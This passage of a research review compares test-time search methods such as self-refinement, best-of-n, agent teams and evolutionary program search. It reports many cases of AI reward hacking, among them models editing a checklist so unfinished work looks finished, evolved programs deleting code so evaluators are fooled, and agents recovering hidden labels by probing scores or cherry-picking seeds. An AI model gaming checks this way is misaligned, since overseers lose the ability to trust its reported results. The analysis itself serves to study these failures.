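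Another option is to choose where a correction begins. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) introduces UPTURN, which keeps the reasoning up to a learned position and continues from there, much like suffix resampling at a decision point. Reflexion instead rewrites the whole solution after a short note. The two methods were compared on the same 16 starting attempts with a generous correction budget. Their average scores were within one point of each other with one model, and UPTURN was ahead with two others. Doubling the budget helped Reflexion most, because full rewrites often ran out of budget before finishing.

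### Teams of agents that share notes

On longer tasks, a search can combine independent runs with runs that share results. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal mathematical proofs. The agents used Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, and an automatic scorer checked every submission. Agents in a team posted their results on a shared forum and could build on one another's work.

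The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On the hardest proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both.

A simple model explains the tradeoff. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is

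μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten runs and 2.5 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 runs. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts about 92 from ten. Sharing notes raised the mean by more than the smaller number of runs cost. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, and the forum posts suggest why its mean may also suffer. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's best solution within ten minutes, and this kind of copying can make a large team settle on one approach too early.

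The formula predicts whether teams win on 9 of the 12 tasks, and it fails mostly where scores are far from normally distributed. The measurements are also rough because each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the result for the best of ten teams depends almost entirely on one or two runs. The budget is measured in agents and hours, not tokens.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Almost all of these experiments measure success with known answers or tests. They provide good evidence about reach and accuracy but little about reward hacking. In the team experiments, for example, the same scorer guided the agents and produced the reported results, so a team that exploited a flaw in the scorer would have appeared more successful.

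Self-refinement may do better on open-ended writing, which its developers largely intended it for. *Beyond Output Critique* cites large gains for Self-Refine on dialogue and on rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, but these gains are over a first draft, not over sampling at equal cost. Mirzaei points out that majority voting, the strongest competitor on mathematics, can't be used for prose because two good essays will rarely match. A search over essays therefore has to rely on human ratings or a model judge, and a judge's scores can rise more than quality does during refinement.

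## Human ratings of text refined against a model judge

In full regeneration and suffix resampling, the model writes a text before it is scored, so the score only determines whether the search keeps the text. In self-refinement with a judge, the judge's comments go into the prompt for the next draft, which gives the model some information about what the judge scores highly.

A hundred-word critique can carry much more information about the scorer than selection can. Picking the best of 16 drafts gives the search at most four bits, enough to identify one of the 16, and accepting or rejecting a redrawn ending gives it one bit. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates three flattering phrases, all three appeared together once in a million independent draws. A judge model with the same bias might comment that the answer could be warmer, and the next draft could contain all three.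 Gradient-guided edits also use information about the scorer, but they need access to its weights.

Comments may also point out real faults, so a rising score could mean that the text is getting better. Checking this requires ratings from people outside the refinement loop, which few researchers have collected.

### The essay study

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) made the first such measurement in which a panel of people used the same rubric as the judge, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a model edit each of 23 personal essays from college applications over five rounds. In each round, a judge wrote comments and gave scores from 1 to 10, and an author rewrote the essay in response. The same model played both roles under different instructions (GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another). Both roles had the rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation,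 depth, detail and style.

The researchers also varied whether the judge and the author each received one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. With 23 essays per setting, each model produced 92 trajectories of six versions, including the original.

The 23 annotators were native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and the researchers had first tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same trajectory. A second copy of the judge, called the offline judge, also scored each essay without seeing the history or influencing later drafts.

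With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ratings and leveled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other items, human ratings stopped improving after the first revision or declined in the last few. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human ratings were rising in the later rounds.

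One of the published trajectories, about a student who leads a choral speaking team, shows how the comments steer the text:

| Version | Change from the version before | Style | Depth | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| First revision | Reworded throughout | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Second revision | New wording in the opening, two sentences added at the end | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Third revision | None | 8 | 8 | 7 |

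After the first revision, the judge's feedback included a question about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The author added two sentences saying that it had, after the joke that had ended the essay, and the depth score rose by two points. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged and the judge gave it a lower score, so a change of a point or two in a single score can be noise.

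### Did the essays exploit the judge?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that the loop pushes essays toward text that both misjudge. But the offline judge was also the same model, with the same rubric, so it should have overrated these essays too. Its scores instead stayed close to the human ratings. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from the contents of the in-loop judge's prompt.

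Here the same essay could get a high score inside the loop and a lower one outside it. This differs from reward hacking in best-of-n, where the scorer is fixed and the search finds texts that it scores too highly. The difference between scores inside and outside the loop is easy to correct by having a fresh copy of the judge score the drafts.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. In one such setting, the judge saw three earlier rounds and the author saw one. The gap was not significant there, but it was significant when both saw one round, so a long history doesn't explain the inflation by itself. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing context matters more than the length of that context, although among the settings with shared context, the gap was larger with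 three rounds than with one.

It is unclear why shared context should matter so much, and the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. Each setting had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not show that the two settings differ. The study does establish that revision alone did not produce the inflation, since every setting involved five rounds of revision.

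The study doesn't show how self-refinement compares with the other moves, because it had no best-of-n arm. The human ratings might have been better or worse if the same judge had picked the best of several independent rewrites. The study also had no arm in which the author revised without comments, and none in which the author and the judge were different models.

### Inflation from the keeping rule

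Self-scores can rise even when the model is given very little history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models refine their own translations for ten rounds, giving them only the latest draft or feedback, and score their drafts on a scale from −25 to 0. For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student rated 50 examples from before and after refinement and found no measurable improvement for any of three models. But GPT-4's average overestimate of its own work grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

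In one example, the source sentence is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as healthy rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he elaborated" and raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

The rule for keeping revisions probably explains part of this. The procedure accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up, so random variation could raise the current draft's score but never lower it. Best-of-n has the same winner's curse, so this part of the inflation is not specific to self-refinement. Pan and colleagues' loop had no such rule, and each new essay replaced the old one whatever its score. Xu and colleagues also found less bias in larger models and when the feedback came from an accurate outside source.

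### Learning to exploit a score within one context

In-context reward hacking is reward hacking that a model develops from feedback in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, credits the term to a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and others, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one of that paper's experiments, a model revised tweets after seeing how much engagement its earlier ones had attracted, and both engagement and toxicity rose. Toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score didn't measure, whereas the essay study compared two measurements of the same thing.

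*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing feedback with independent draws. In its main task, a model can earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research work looks finished. After each failed attempt, the model receives its reward, writes a reflection on how to do better and tries again, with the attempt, reward and reflection still in its prompt.

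GPT-4o mini cheated in 2 percent of these sequences but never in 10,000 independent attempts. Even if its true rate in independent attempts were 3 in 10,000, about the highest consistent with that result, it would need about 67 independent attempts to reach a 2 percent chance of cheating, far more than a sequence contained. Other models cheated in up to 97 percent of sequences, and more capable models tended to cheat more often and after fewer attempts.

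This trend is the opposite of the one in the essay study, where the stronger model showed less reward hacking. Both trends could be real, because a stronger model may be better both at judging essays and at working out what a score rewards. The experiment shows that feedback can lead a model to hacks it would otherwise rarely find. But the checklist task had no honest way to earn the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose a hack when it could also improve its work honestly.

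Gallego wrote a flaw into the rubrics for creative writing tasks by adding a fake scoring function that gave full marks to any text with a certain irrelevant word. On average, five models used the word 59 percent of the time, and about 42 percent of the time when instructed not to game the rubric. Gallego then had each model critique its answer, rewrite the rubric and answer again using the new one. This cut the rate to 3.2 percent, and a separate model judge rated the new answers at least as highly as the old ones.

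The remedy suits a flaw that somebody has written down. A judge's slight preference for essays that end on a moral isn't in any rubric, so there would be nothing to delete.

### Ratings that persist from one task to the next

Feedback does more damage when an agent carries it over to other tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 short histories of past actions and their ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each model a new request with the matching history in its prompt. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned high ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the histories. In one case, an agent offered a refund the customer had not asked for.

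In a longer simulation with an older model, safety held steady until about round 60 and then collapsed, shortly after the agent received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. Telling agents to treat past experiences as references rather than rules lowered the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

Wahi describes a similar problem in a production system that revised a shared prompt against a model judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. An exploit in a shared prompt affects every later answer rather than a single essay, but the prompt is easy to inspect and roll back.

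### Papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Much of the recent work with newer models concerns scientific papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the source files of 60 conference submissions and an AI review of each, and asked them to rewrite the papers. One rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose, though less than those from GPT reviewers, so the effect does not require the writer and the judge to be the same model.

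Baumann and colleagues regard this as gaming because the rewrites mostly added hedges and emphatic words, plus some interpretations the results did not support. Nobody re-rated the rewritten papers, so some of the gain could still come from clearer writing.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 papers, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. The model based each review only on the current version of the paper, much like the offline judge's scoring in the essay study. They also had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly, a valuable control because review scores are noisy.

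| Editing instructions | Score rose, % of papers | Score fell, % of papers |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, reviewed again | 27 | 28 |
| Based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt | 31 | 25 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36 | 22 |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36 | 28 |

More than a quarter of scores rose without any editing, so the 36 percent that rose after cosmetic edits overstates the effect of those edits. The effect was small but statistically significant. With the prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' version, the change did not meet Hatzel and colleagues' strict threshold for significance. Allowing the model to invent evidence helped less than expected, perhaps because the model seldom did so or because the additions clashed with the rest of the paper.

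*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that after revision based on AI reviews, average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. The AI reviewers had previously rejected all of these papers. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time even without changes, and *LLM-REVal* has no control for this effect.

The size of the gain also depends on the combination of writer and judge. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewrites by Opus 4.8 raised the overall score by 0.29 after one round and 0.41 after two in the standard setting, and a third round added little. Rewrites by GPT-5.5 raised it by only 0.08 after three rounds.

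### Separating the comments from the extra work

A refined draft has received both more work and more feedback, and the essay study could not separate the effects of the two. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) includes the control that study lacked. Seven models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data analyses and short papers and graded the others' work and their own. Writers revised twice, each time in a new session with their old files and the grader's comments. In a second condition, they had the same time and tools but no comments.

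Models that had not written the comments graded the final versions. Excluding Haiku 4.5, the weakest writer, projects revised with comments averaged 78 percent and those revised without comments averaged 74. The four-point difference is therefore unlikely to come from fitting the text to one grader's preferences, but it could still reflect preferences the graders share.

Models marked their own final submissions about 9 points higher than other graders did. The writer and the grader did not share a conversation, so a model can favor its own work even without that shared context. The 9-point gap probably includes both the model's general preference for its own writing and the effect of two revisions it made to satisfy its own comments. People marked only student projects in this study, so there are no human ratings to check which graders were right.

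Comments can also make a text worse when the judge lacks information. For example, a user may want an answer in under 100 words, and a judge that was not given the limit may recommend adding detail. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this kind of situation. When the judge was not given the constraints, revised answers ended up worse than the first drafts in both question answering and instruction-following tests. In the instruction-following tests, each further round made the answers worse, and giving the judge the user's request without the constraints did not prevent this. Best-of-n with the same uninformed judge might do less harm, because every candidate would come from a prompt that includes the constraints.

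Several of these experiments suggest stopping early. Alexander's projects gained 13 points from the first revision and 5 from the second, and human ratings in the essay study mostly stopped improving after one round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that repeated self-revision helps little after the first pass, and recommends using the computation for independent samples or outside checks instead. A judge's own scores are unreliable for deciding when to stop. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), an editor model scored each new draft with its previous critique in its input, and its scores rose every round. A similar setup inflated scores in the essay study.

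For questions with a definite answer, the judge can work out its own answer before reading the candidate's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which concerns training, this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. Essays and stories have no definite answer, so the usual safeguard is to evaluate them with a judge that wasn't used during revision.

In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote science fiction stories and commented on one another's first drafts. Each then revised without seeing the others' revisions, which was meant to keep the stories from converging. GPT-4o, which had no role in the writing, scored the revised stories higher than stories written in one attempt, and nine human raters gave the revised stories scores close to GPT-4o's. But the human raters did not score the single-attempt stories, so the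 evidence of improvement comes only from GPT-4o. No published study seems to have asked people to compare refined drafts with best-of-n selections made by the same judge.

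## Records from systems that search over programs

Software can run a program and measure its speed or count the tests it passes. A search over programs therefore needs no human or model judge and can continue for hundreds or thousands of steps. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind, and several open-source systems follow its design. Their developers have published many high scores but few comparisons of local edits with full resampling, so most of the evidence comes from run logs and appendices.

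### Patches and rewrites

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes AlphaEvolve's loop. Each step has four parts:

1. The software picks a stored program as the parent, favoring high scores and variety, and puts it in a prompt with other good programs as examples.
2. A language model writes a patch or, if the editable part is short, a full rewrite. A patch quotes some existing lines and gives their replacements, and the software swaps them in.
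3. An evaluator runs the new program on a cheap test and then, if it does well enough, on an expensive one.
4. The software stores the program with its score.

To change ten lines of a 400-line program, the model writes about 20 lines for a patch and 400 for a rewrite. A full rewrite is a form of self-refinement rather than full regeneration, because the model sees the parent program. A patch is also self-refinement, but the software copies everything outside the quoted lines exactly. Like a token edit, a patch keeps the text on both sides of a change, but it can change several distant places at once. In the car problem, one patch could correct line 3 and every later line that depends on it.

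### Mixing small and large changes

Repeatedly patching a program tends to preserve its original algorithm, so these systems store a population of programs instead of a single current one. Many use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. This way, a mediocre program with an unusual design can survive and become a parent later. Some systems also split the population into islands, which develop separately and occasionally exchange good programs, somewhat like swaps between chains in parallel tempering.

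Other systems schedule the size of the change directly. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches for faster GPU code, favoring full rewrites at a high temperature early on and patches at a low temperature later. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90 percent of requests to small models, which make targeted edits. At regular intervals, it groups the stored programs by their features, takes the best from each group, and asks a larger model for an algorithm unlike any of them. Tanveer calls this step a paradigm shift. It is close to a restart, although the larger model still sees earlier programs.

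LEVI also starts from several deliberately different programs. Without them, its average final score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on a problem about ordering database transactions, and from 50.2 to 42.3 on one about scheduling jobs on cheap servers that may shut down. Removing them also changed how the system divided programs into cells, which may explain part of the drop.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, found that patches from a single starting program made little progress. A language model stores intermediate results for every input token in its KV cache, and an eviction policy decides which to delete to save memory. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to search for short programs that choose which tokens to keep. The proxy score was the model's accuracy after eviction on RULER, a set of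 long-input tasks.

Their first searches began with a program that ranked tokens by five signals, such as how much attention each token receives. Progress stalled, and a later version fell about 40 points behind existing methods when it had to delete 83 percent of the cache. The researchers then wrote a new starting program themselves, guided by earlier research and built on three different signals. It scored about 91.2 before any search, and 25 steps of patching added about 0.2.

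They separately tested whether the search could make that change by itself, running it five times from the original five-signal program for 500 steps each. The programs could use 17 signals, including the three better ones, but none used any of those three. The best program from the first run scored 73.4. More islands and higher temperatures did not help.

The study used a fairly small model and had no runs with full rewrites, so a stronger model or a different move might have succeeded. The contents of the prompt also affect what the search can find. After the researchers wrote the names of the three signals into the starting program as required inputs, a later run adopted one of them and reached 90.1.

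### How much the size of a change matters

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets the search choose among three instructions to the model: make small edits that preserve the program's structure (local refinement), write a different design (structural variation), or change the program without limits (free-form change). When the best score stops rising, a language model writes a new strategy for choosing parents and instructions. The table shows the total gain under each instruction in one run per task, with the number of steps in parentheses. In the Heilbronn problem, the program has to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

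| Task | Free-form | Structural | Mixed | Local refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 0.04 (21) | 0.18 (35) | – | 0.03 (14) |
| Circle packing | 0.59 (21) | 0.043 (27) | 0.004 (10) | under 0.001 (30) |
| Heilbronn triangle | 0.853 (36) | 0 (10) | 0.026 (13) | 0.121 (26) |

Structural variation gained most on signal processing. On the Heilbronn problem it gained nothing, and local refinement did better. The large gains from free-form change mostly reflect the order of the phases, since free-form change came first on all three tasks. In circle packing, free-form change raised the score from 0.36 to about 0.95, where 1 is roughly the best earlier result, and left little for later phases to gain. The strategies also changed how they chose parents. The figures are grouped by the instruction in the prompt, not by how much of the program the model changed.

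On some tasks the strategy hardly mattered. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, choosing parents at random and always asking for free-form changes averaged 0.738 on the database task LLM-SQL, compared with 0.728 for EvoX.

No experiment in these papers changes only the type of move, though Tanveer's test of paradigm shifts comes closest. Each figure below is the average of three runs with a budget of $0.50.

| Version of LEVI | Transaction ordering | Job scheduling | GPU load balancing |
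|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.7 | 51.6 | 63.9 |
| Larger model used only for ordinary edits | 66.4 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| Small model only, including paradigm shifts | 67.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 |

The first two rows use a similar mix of models but different moves. The row with paradigm shifts is 3.4 points higher on load balancing, but individual runs ranged from 60.0 to 66.1 with them and from 57.1 to 63.9 without, so three runs are too few to tell whether they help. The small model did worst on this task even with paradigm shifts, which suggests that asking for a new algorithm helps only if the model can supply one. On transaction ordering, where most good programs belonged to one family of algorithms, the full system had the lowest average. LEVI can also request an ordinary edit as either a patch or a complete program, but Tanveer does not compare the two.

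Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Revise Step-by-Step*, compared revision with other methods at about 7,000 tokens per programming problem. Their system, ReLoc, drafts several programs, then repeatedly asks for revised versions of the current one and moves to the version with the highest score. Each revision is a complete program, not a patch, and the model sees the results of two or three public tests before writing it. ReLoc solved 38.4 percent of problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.6 percent for Tree of Thoughts, which builds a solution from scratch by searching over partial ones. But ReLoc also had its own reward model, and changing the score makes a large difference:

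| Method | Score used in the search | LiveCodeBench, % solved | TACO, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Share of public tests passed | 30.2 | 10.8 |
| ReLoc | Share of public tests passed | 33.5 | 10.3 |
| ReLoc | Reward model trained on correctness | 35.9 | 9.7 |
| ReLoc | Reward model trained on revision distance | 38.4 | 13.3 |

When both use the same score, revision leads best-of-n by 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench and trails by half a point on TACO, a set of harder problems. Those gaps are about nine problems out of 268 and one out of 200, so both could be chance. ReLoc's first drafts also followed written plans, which best-of-n did not use.

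The last row uses a score designed for revision, called revision distance. It is the smallest number of revisions that turned a program into a correct one in the training data. A program with a hopeless method and one with a sound method and a small bug may both fail every public test, but the second is closer to a solution. The reward model learns to rank the second program higher, which gives the search the partial credit that local moves need.

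### Guidelines that a rewrite mostly replaced

In *AGAR*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much text survives a rewrite. Their system searches over programs, but the text they measured was the guidelines for the parts of the system that make decisions such as which parent to use. A model periodically criticized these guidelines in light of recent results and rewrote them.

Across 206 runs and 9,844 updates, adjacent versions of the guidelines had a similarity of 0.18, and the first and last versions in a run had a similarity of 2 to 6 percent. The guidelines reached their 2,000-character limit at the first update of every run, and nothing checked whether a new version worked better than the old one. Li and colleagues conclude that the updates were resampling the guidelines instead of improving them.

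Rewrites do not always replace this much. The programs in Gu and colleagues' revision chains stayed very similar to one another, although the two similarity measures may not be comparable because Li and colleagues do not define theirs. Two sets of guidelines can also give the same advice in different words, so a low similarity does not prove that the rewrites lost useful advice.

Li and colleagues replaced the rewrite of the guidelines with a local edit. They made the guidelines a numbered list, and each update could add at most one rule and change or remove one other. The system waited several periods before judging a new rule, so that programs written under it had time to produce descendants, and could then undo the change. Model calls per update fell from eight to two, partly because the system stopped updating two sets of guidelines that no code used. The new rules were also easier to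 inspect. But Li and colleagues report no scores from before and after the switch, so there is no evidence that it improved the search. Even a higher score would not have shown that the local edit was responsible, because the new version also added the delayed check.

### Programs that exploit their evaluator

In two of Poudel and colleagues' runs, the winning program scored 95.6 with 88 percent of the cache supposedly deleted, compared with 95.7 when nothing was deleted. The researchers found that both programs had kept all the tokens. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best k came last, then returned only those k. The model had removed the five characters that selected the last k, and the evaluator did not check how many tokens the program returned. With those characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

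The second case comes from a run of 1,500 steps. At step 1,073, the best program used the three good signals and scored 90.7. By step 1,264, another program had the top score, 95.6. That program was missing the same five characters, this time in code that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce those marks, and its standard prompt did not mention them.

All the moves in these runs were patches, and the change that mattered was tiny, so each exploit probably appeared in a single step. The published record does not confirm this, because it shows the altered line but not the parent program or the rest of the patch, and a patch can replace a whole function. In the second case, the exploit did not descend from the legitimate program it displaced. No runs used full rewrites, so the study also cannot show whether they would have made the omission more or less likely.

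Such a mistake can be rare and still affect many runs. If one patch in about 700 removes those characters, half of all 500-step runs will contain at least one such patch. The search will then keep the patched program, because no legitimate program scores nearly as high.

Akhbari lists several exploits by the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for training methods. Some agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result, which is best-of-n applied to noise. Others ran the unit tests directly to get the answers. Agents also recovered hidden labels by submitting both possible answers for an example and comparing the scores.

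The label exploit works by changing one answer at a time. If a test has 100 yes-or-no answers and returns an exact score, an agent can learn all 100 this way in about 101 submissions, while independent guesses would all be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. For the other exploits, Akhbari does not show how the agents' code changed from one version to the next.

Akhbari also argues that the winner's curse applies even when a search spreads its candidates over many generations. This does not show whether local edits or full resampling is more affected. A thousand patched versions of one program may share most of their scoring errors, which vary more among a thousand independent programs.

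### Why these records are weaker than experiments

Many of these systems choose their moves in response to earlier results. If a system prompts for structural variation only when progress has stalled, that move will look worse than one used while progress was easy. A controlled test would apply patches and full rewrites many times to each of a set of stored parent programs, using the same model and budget, and compare the resulting scores. The systems already store suitable parents, but none of these papers reports such a test.

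The stored programs are also a selected sample. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, only about 12 percent of the model's proposals passed the evaluator's tests and entered the archive. MAP-Elites then replaces weaker programs with better ones, so an archive alone cannot show how often each move failed.

Known exploits are also a selected sample, because gradual exploits are harder to notice than sudden ones. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because a score of 95.6 was close to the score with nothing deleted. A program that kept 20 percent of the tokens instead of the permitted 12 might have scored a few points higher and been accepted as an improvement. Because the check was missing, a search could have reached such a program gradually, keeping a few more tokens at each step. We therefore can't tell from the documented cases whether gradual or sudden exploits are more common.
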